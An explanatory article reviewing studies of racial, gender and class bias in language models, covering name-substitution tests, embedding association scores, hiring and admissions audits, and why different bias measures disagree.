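Name substitution works best for groups with many distinctive names. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write to job applicants to accept or reject them, and found small but statistically significant differences between groups. They considered only first names that occurred more than 1,000 times in a large dataset, and assigned each name the race of more than half the people who had it. They assigned gender the same way, using Social Security records. For each of six groups (Black, white and Hispanic women and men), they took the 50 names with the highest share of people of that group's race, 300 in all.

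Fewer than 15 Asian names met the requirements, so the team left Asian applicants out, and the study did not measure discrimination against them. The ranking also favours the most distinctive names, so the Black group excludes Black applicants whose names are equally common among white people. A model may be least likely to recognise these applicants as Black.

Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) did include Asian names in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*. They gave models film dialogues between a man and a woman, changed the names, and asked what the relationship was. The models recognised fewer romances when both names suggested the same gender, and also when either name was Asian. With two Asian names, Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, found 68% of the romances, compared with 71% when the letters X and Y replaced the names.

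The lower figure for Asian couples may reflect how poorly the model distinguishes gender in Asian names, rather than a stereotype about Asian couples. Sancheti and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a name's gender from the model's internal representation of it. The classifier was right for 99.9% of white names, 96.4% of Black names and 80.5% of Hispanic names, but only 53.3% of Asian names, no better than always guessing the more common gender. The model is more likely to predict romance between a man and a woman, so it may miss Asian couples because it doesn't register that the speakers' genders differ. The team did not prove this explanation. Asian couples lose out in either case, but the remedy would differ depending on whether the cause is gender or race.

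Nearly all of the 20 Asian names in that experiment are Vietnamese, so the results may not apply to Indian or Japanese names. An and colleagues had already warned in the SODAPOP paper that "Asian" covers very different naming traditions, and that a name's associations change with time and place.

Several of the papers add that a person may not identify with the group that most people of the same name belong to. This matters most for gender. The Social Security records give the sex people were assigned at birth, so An and Rudinger could not study the names that transgender people choose for themselves, or fairness to nonbinary people. Sancheti and colleagues widened the range by including names that both sexes use, such as Peyton, but most people called Peyton are not nonbinary, and many nonbinary people have other names. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models in *On the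 Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, and also found it hard to detect bias reliably from how the models represent the gender of names. A first name gives hardly any information about sexual orientation or disability.

### Naming the group instead

Researchers can avoid proxies by naming the group in the test sentence. Rudinger also co-wrote *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022), which did this for more than 50 groups, including blind people, Mormons, refugees, teenagers and Republicans. The team used 16 pairs of opposite traits from social psychology, such as powerless and powerful, and measured how readily two models linked each trait to each group. They also asked people in the United States how American society sees 25 of the groups. The best match between a model's ranking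 of the traits and the human ranking was a Kendall's tau of 0.199. This is closer to 0, which indicates no relation, than to 1, which indicates an identical order, though the team called it moderate.

They also tested combinations, such as "Asian teenager", and checked which half the model's associations resembled more. Age and political stance tended to have more influence, and race and nationality less. This shows only which categories counted for more when a sentence named two, not which ones the models stereotyped most. The result is still relevant to name tests. Most of them label names only by race and gender, but a name can also suggest a person's age, though seldom their politics.

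Naming groups directly also has drawbacks. Cao and colleagues admitted that their sentences were unlike ordinary writing and needed different wordings to bring out stereotypes in the two models. Group words can also imply other traits, so someone asked about "men" may picture straight white men. Newer models may recognise what such a question is about. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 rejected the claim that women are bad managers but still preferred men's names for leading a management workshop.

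Rudinger took no part in the October 2026 study by Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, who are also at the University of Maryland. They gave small open models two names and a sentence with a gap, such as one about a company's next director, and asked which name fitted better. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 answers from each. The order of the names had the strongest influence. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the first name as the second. Gender, age, popularity and race followed, and the models generally preferred names that were female, older, more popular and whiter.

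The preferences were less uniform than this summary suggests. In the statistical analysis, which separates the influences, all five models favoured female and popular names, but one did not favour older names and two did not favour whiter ones. Some of the preference for older names may not be bias, because several sentences implied the person's age. A name from the 1980s, for example, suits a sentence about a 45th birthday better than one from the 2010s. The number of tokens in a name made no visible difference, but Bhetwal and colleagues looked only at averages and drew their names from the 500 most popular of each decade and sex, which leaves out most of the rare names that models split into several tokens.

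They described their forced-choice test as measuring association more than harm. They also found that a name's popularity had its own influence, which they ranked above that of race. This is the most useful result for other name tests, because a test that compared common white names with rarer Black ones would have counted part of that influence as racial bias.

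## Does a bias score predict unfair treatment in use?

A model can associate a name with a trait without treating anyone unfairly because of it. Such associations matter mainly because they may predict downstream harm, which is unfair treatment of people when someone uses the system for a real purpose. Rudinger and her co-authors looked for bias in models' internal representations in two studies, and had models decide who gets a job or a university place in two others. None of the four studies examined a system in actual use.

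### Bias in internal representations

Researchers call a bias score intrinsic if they compute it from a model's internal representations rather than from what the model does in a task. An early example, the Word Embedding Association Test, works on the lists of numbers that represent single words. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which Rudinger co-wrote, extended the test to sentences. The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, puts each word into a sentence that adds almost no meaning, such as "This is Katie" or "This is a friend". It then measures how close the encoder's lists of numbers for these sentences are to one another.

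They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Take a sentence *w*, a set *A* of sentences with pleasant words and a set *B* with unpleasant ones. The association score is the average similarity of *w* to the first set minus its average similarity to the second:

s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*)

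The effect size then compares two groups of names, *X* and *Y*. It is the difference between their average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

d = [mean s(*x*, *A*, *B*) − mean s(*y*, *A*, *B*)] / standard deviation of s(*w*, *A*, *B*)

In a made-up example where European American names average 0.06, African American names average 0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.04, the effect size is 1. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle the names between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled difference is larger than the real one. A very small p-value means that random shuffling rarely produces such a large difference, while a p-value near 1 means that the association is in the opposite direction.

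The team's results for seven encoders seemed to show progress, but some of them made the team doubt the test. In the sentence test of European and African American names, the effect size was 1.07 for InferSent, an encoder from 2017, and 0.05 for BERT, which was then new. But two other versions of the test, which should give similar results, gave different ones for BERT. One measures whether an encoder associates men with mathematics and women with art, and the other replaces mathematics with science. For the simplest encoder, both p-values were 0.00001, while for BERT one was 0.00001 and the other 0.14.

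ELMo, another encoder, produced a stranger pattern across three tests that compare the same two groups of names using smaller and smaller sets of words. With fewer words, the evidence should get weaker and the p-values should rise, but ELMo's fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. Judging by these p-values, ELMo seemed to favour African American names in the first test and European American names in the third.

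May and colleagues inferred that the encoders did not treat each set of words as examples of one concept, such as "pleasant", so a result for the tested words might not hold for others. As with the Winogender schemas, they warned that failing to find bias does not show that there is none. They also suspected that cosine similarity was a poor measure for these encoders, and that the biases it revealed might therefore not carry over to applications. They suggested measuring bias in the applications instead. These doubts weaken positive results as well as negative ones. If the sets of words do not stand for coherent concepts, a significant score shows a pattern in the tested sentences, but calling that pattern a bias against a group requires more evidence.

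In their 2025 study of gender and occupation, An and colleagues directly compared an intrinsic measure with models' behaviour. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's representation over thousands of sentences, and found the direction along which the pairs differed most. They used a first name's position along this direction to score how feminine the name's representation was. Across 470 names, the score correlated with the share of people with that name who are women, at 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Mistral-7B. The score also shifted when the sentence mentioned an occupation that is mostly male or mostly female.

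The team then inserted each of the 470 names into short biographies of people in 28 occupations and asked four open models for the person's occupation. One biography described a sports enthusiast who writes daily devotions. Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan and "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

For each occupation, the team measured how the share of women among people with a given name correlated with how often the model got the occupation right, and how the name's internal score correlated with the probability that the model gave the right occupation. Ranking the 28 occupations by each correlation produced roughly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral.

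For single occupations, however, the internal figure did not always match the bias in behaviour. In Llama, "nurse" had one of the strongest behavioural biases, at 0.66, but an internal figure of only 0.12. For "accountant", the behavioural bias was slight, at −0.10, but the internal figure was −0.42. Because of such mismatches, An and colleagues found it hard to detect bias reliably from the internal measure. This was so even though the measure drew on the model's own answers to the same biographies, which someone trying to predict bias without running the task would not have.

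### Hiring emails and college applications

In their 2024 hiring study, An and colleagues looked at decisions instead. They asked models to write an email to each applicant without saying whether the applicant had been accepted, so the model had to choose. Their 820 templates combined 41 roles (one unspecified), four ways of describing the applicant's qualifications (including not mentioning them), and five phrasings. Five models wrote over 2 million emails. A simple classifier then sorted the emails into acceptances and rejections without seeing the names. The table covers the seven roles tested on every model.

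| Model | Highest acceptance rate | Lowest acceptance rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | Black women, 55.36% | White women, 52.61% | 2.75 |
| Llama2-7b | Black women, 51.00% | Hispanic men, 48.56% | 2.44 |
| Llama2-13b | White women, 35.13% | Hispanic men, 31.57% | 3.56 |
| Llama2-70b | Black women, 28.06% | Hispanic women, 26.46% | 1.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hispanic women, 28.23% | Hispanic men, 24.45% | 3.78 |

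Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rates in only three of the five models, although one of the paper's headings describes their rates as "uniformly lowest". Black women's names did significantly better than average in three models, unlike in the 2004 experiment with human employers. GPT-3.5 accepted Hispanic women most often and Hispanic men least often, so a single figure for Hispanic applicants would have hidden both results.

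The ranking also changed with the prompt. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, Mistral accepted 77.3% of applicants with White women's names and 76.5% of those with White men's. When the prompt described applicants as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 42.9% of those with White women's names and 52.8% of those with White men's. A test with only the first wording would have missed this gap of about ten points, and most of the gap disappears in the average over all the wordings. The team suggested that the models' sensitivity to race and gender may be "idiosyncratic and prompt-sensitive". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) repeats that description.

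An and colleagues did not expect employers to use a model in quite this way, but they called the experiment a possible "canary in the coalmine", an early warning of bias elsewhere. If a name affects a model's output when the model has little other information about an applicant, it may also do so when the model screens résumés or helps with other decisions at work. The team acknowledged that they had not simulated real hiring, where an employer has far more information. That information could make the name matter less, or it could give further hints about the applicant's race. The experiment gives good reason to check other stages of hiring for bias, but it does not measure bias there.

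The team also worried that small gaps could add up over a series of decisions. Over all 41 roles, Llama2-13b accepted 30.38% of applicants with Hispanic men's names and 34.02% of those with White women's, a ratio of 0.89. As an illustration, if applicants had to pass three independent stages with these same rates, the ratio would fall to 0.71. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, 28 with Hispanic men's names and 39 with White women's would get through. Real stages are unlikely to be so alike, and if the gap changed direction between them, as it did between Mistral's prompts, part of it would cancel out.

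Rudinger also co-wrote an audit of college admissions that gave the models more information. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 artificial applicants whose family income, grades, test scores and activities were realistically related. Four small open models made 4.8 million decisions about them for 60 American universities, then about 240,000 that they had to explain.

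The models favoured poorer applicants over others with similar academic records. Being in the first generation of a family to attend college multiplied an applicant's odds of admission (the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection) by 1.89 in Gemma, 5.75 in Mistral and 10.30 in Qwen. Qualifying for a waiver of the application fee roughly doubled the odds. The fourth model, Llama, rejected nearly everyone. Real admissions often work against such applicants, so anyone who expected the models to copy existing inequality would have predicted the wrong direction of bias.

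According to the abstract, explaining the decision amplified this preference, but the detailed results are mixed. The multiplier for first-generation applicants fell in all three models that allow a comparison (from 10.30 to 7.22 in Qwen), while the multiplier for fee waivers rose in two and fell in one. The clearest support for the abstract is that when the models reversed decisions, they generally turned more rejections into admissions for poorer applicants. Llama began admitting people at ordinary rates once it had to give reasons, so the form of the request could matter more than anything in the application. Nghiem and colleagues cautioned against calling the models either a force for equity or prejudiced against the rich. The artificial applications also had no essays, which real admissions officers consider.

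### Do the tests agree with realistic use, or with one another?

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), from outside Rudinger's group, tests more directly whether bias scores predict bias in use. The researchers took three standard measures of gender bias about occupations, all based on the next word a model predicts, and adapted them to longer texts that people might request: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. The standard scores had no significant correlation with the scores on the longer texts, and choosing the model with the least biased standard scores was no better than chance at finding the least biased model on the longer texts. This is strong evidence against using standard scores to choose a model for such uses, but it does not show how well a test resembling a hiring decision would predict bias in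 hiring.

Different tests may not agree about which model is more biased. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of gender bias on ten leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2. Eight of the tests found bias. The other two allow answers such as "unknown" or "equal", which most of the models now give nearly every time. The eight tests' rankings of the models agreed no more than expected by chance (p = 0.83). Their Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07.

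Individual models could score very differently on two tests of gender bias. On WinoBias, a pronoun test from the same year as the Winogender schemas, Mistral Large had the strongest male-stereotyped bias of the ten models, at 0.83, where 0 is neutral. On a hiring test that asked models to choose between equally qualified men and women, it scored exactly 0. GPT-5.2 scored 0.11 on the pronoun test but −0.62 on the hiring test, strongly favouring women. Claude Sonnet 4 was not ranked because it refused to choose in the hiring test, although refusing was arguably the right response. In a similar test with social class in place of gender, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, which is consistent with the preference in the admissions audit.

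Guey and colleagues think the tests disagree mainly because they measure different things. Their evidence comes from adding six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart. Some tests then became more consistent between the two halves of their questions, but the tests still did not agree with one another. This evidence is not conclusive, because each test had only 12 to 40 questions, several remained very unreliable, and the study was large enough to rule out only strong agreement. But whether the tests disagree because of noise or because they measure different things, a buyer cannot use one of these scores to decide which model is fairer.

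A lower score on the same test can mislead too. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) translated 362 English test items into seven languages and gave them to ten open models. A score of 0.5 means a model has no preference between a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and a higher score means it leans towards the stereotype. The average was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language, down to 0.505 in Swahili. For Hindi, Korean and Swahili, the drop was clearly larger than the drop from rewording the English items.

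The scores for single items were as far from 0.5 in those languages as in English, so the models may not be less biased in them. Suppose that two items each score 0.7 in English, and that their translations score 0.7 and 0.3. The average falls from 0.7 to 0.5, although the preferences are just as strong. Something like this may have happened, because the correlation between an item's English score and its translated score was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 when the item was just reworded in English. Kumar concluded that the average cannot distinguish less bias from a different pattern of bias.

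An average over a group can also hide what happens to individual applicants. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of artificial résumés under different names. Rudinger did not co-write the paper, but three of its four authors had worked with her on the admissions audit. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the candidate suited the job. Two models then rated the candidates from 1 to 10.

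The judges' ratings differed between racial groups when they read the résumés themselves, but the differences were negligible when they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong. Yet the share of résumés whose ratings differed by two points or more across their eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with one judge and from 8.1% to 20.6% with the other. Much of this instability had little to do with the names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name sharply changed the tone of the fourth sentence, running the model again with the same name did so too. In this two-stage process, a consistent gap between groups did not build up as it does in the illustration above. The second stage mostly added arbitrariness, which can still keep a person from getting a job.

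A bias test can become less useful for predicting unfair treatment if developers correct the particular bias it measures. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) put names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the people described. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. For Arab names, the advantage was 7.6 points. But 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Many of these differences were too small to be significant for any single model.

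The results changed when dialect replaced names as the sign of race. Törnberg wrote short self-introductions with the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models rated the writers of the dialect versions as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average, and the difference was significant for 14 models. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained their models not to discriminate by name in hiring because auditors look for that most, though the experiment did not test this explanation. An auditor who tested hiring only with names would have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed a dialect penalty about ten times as large.
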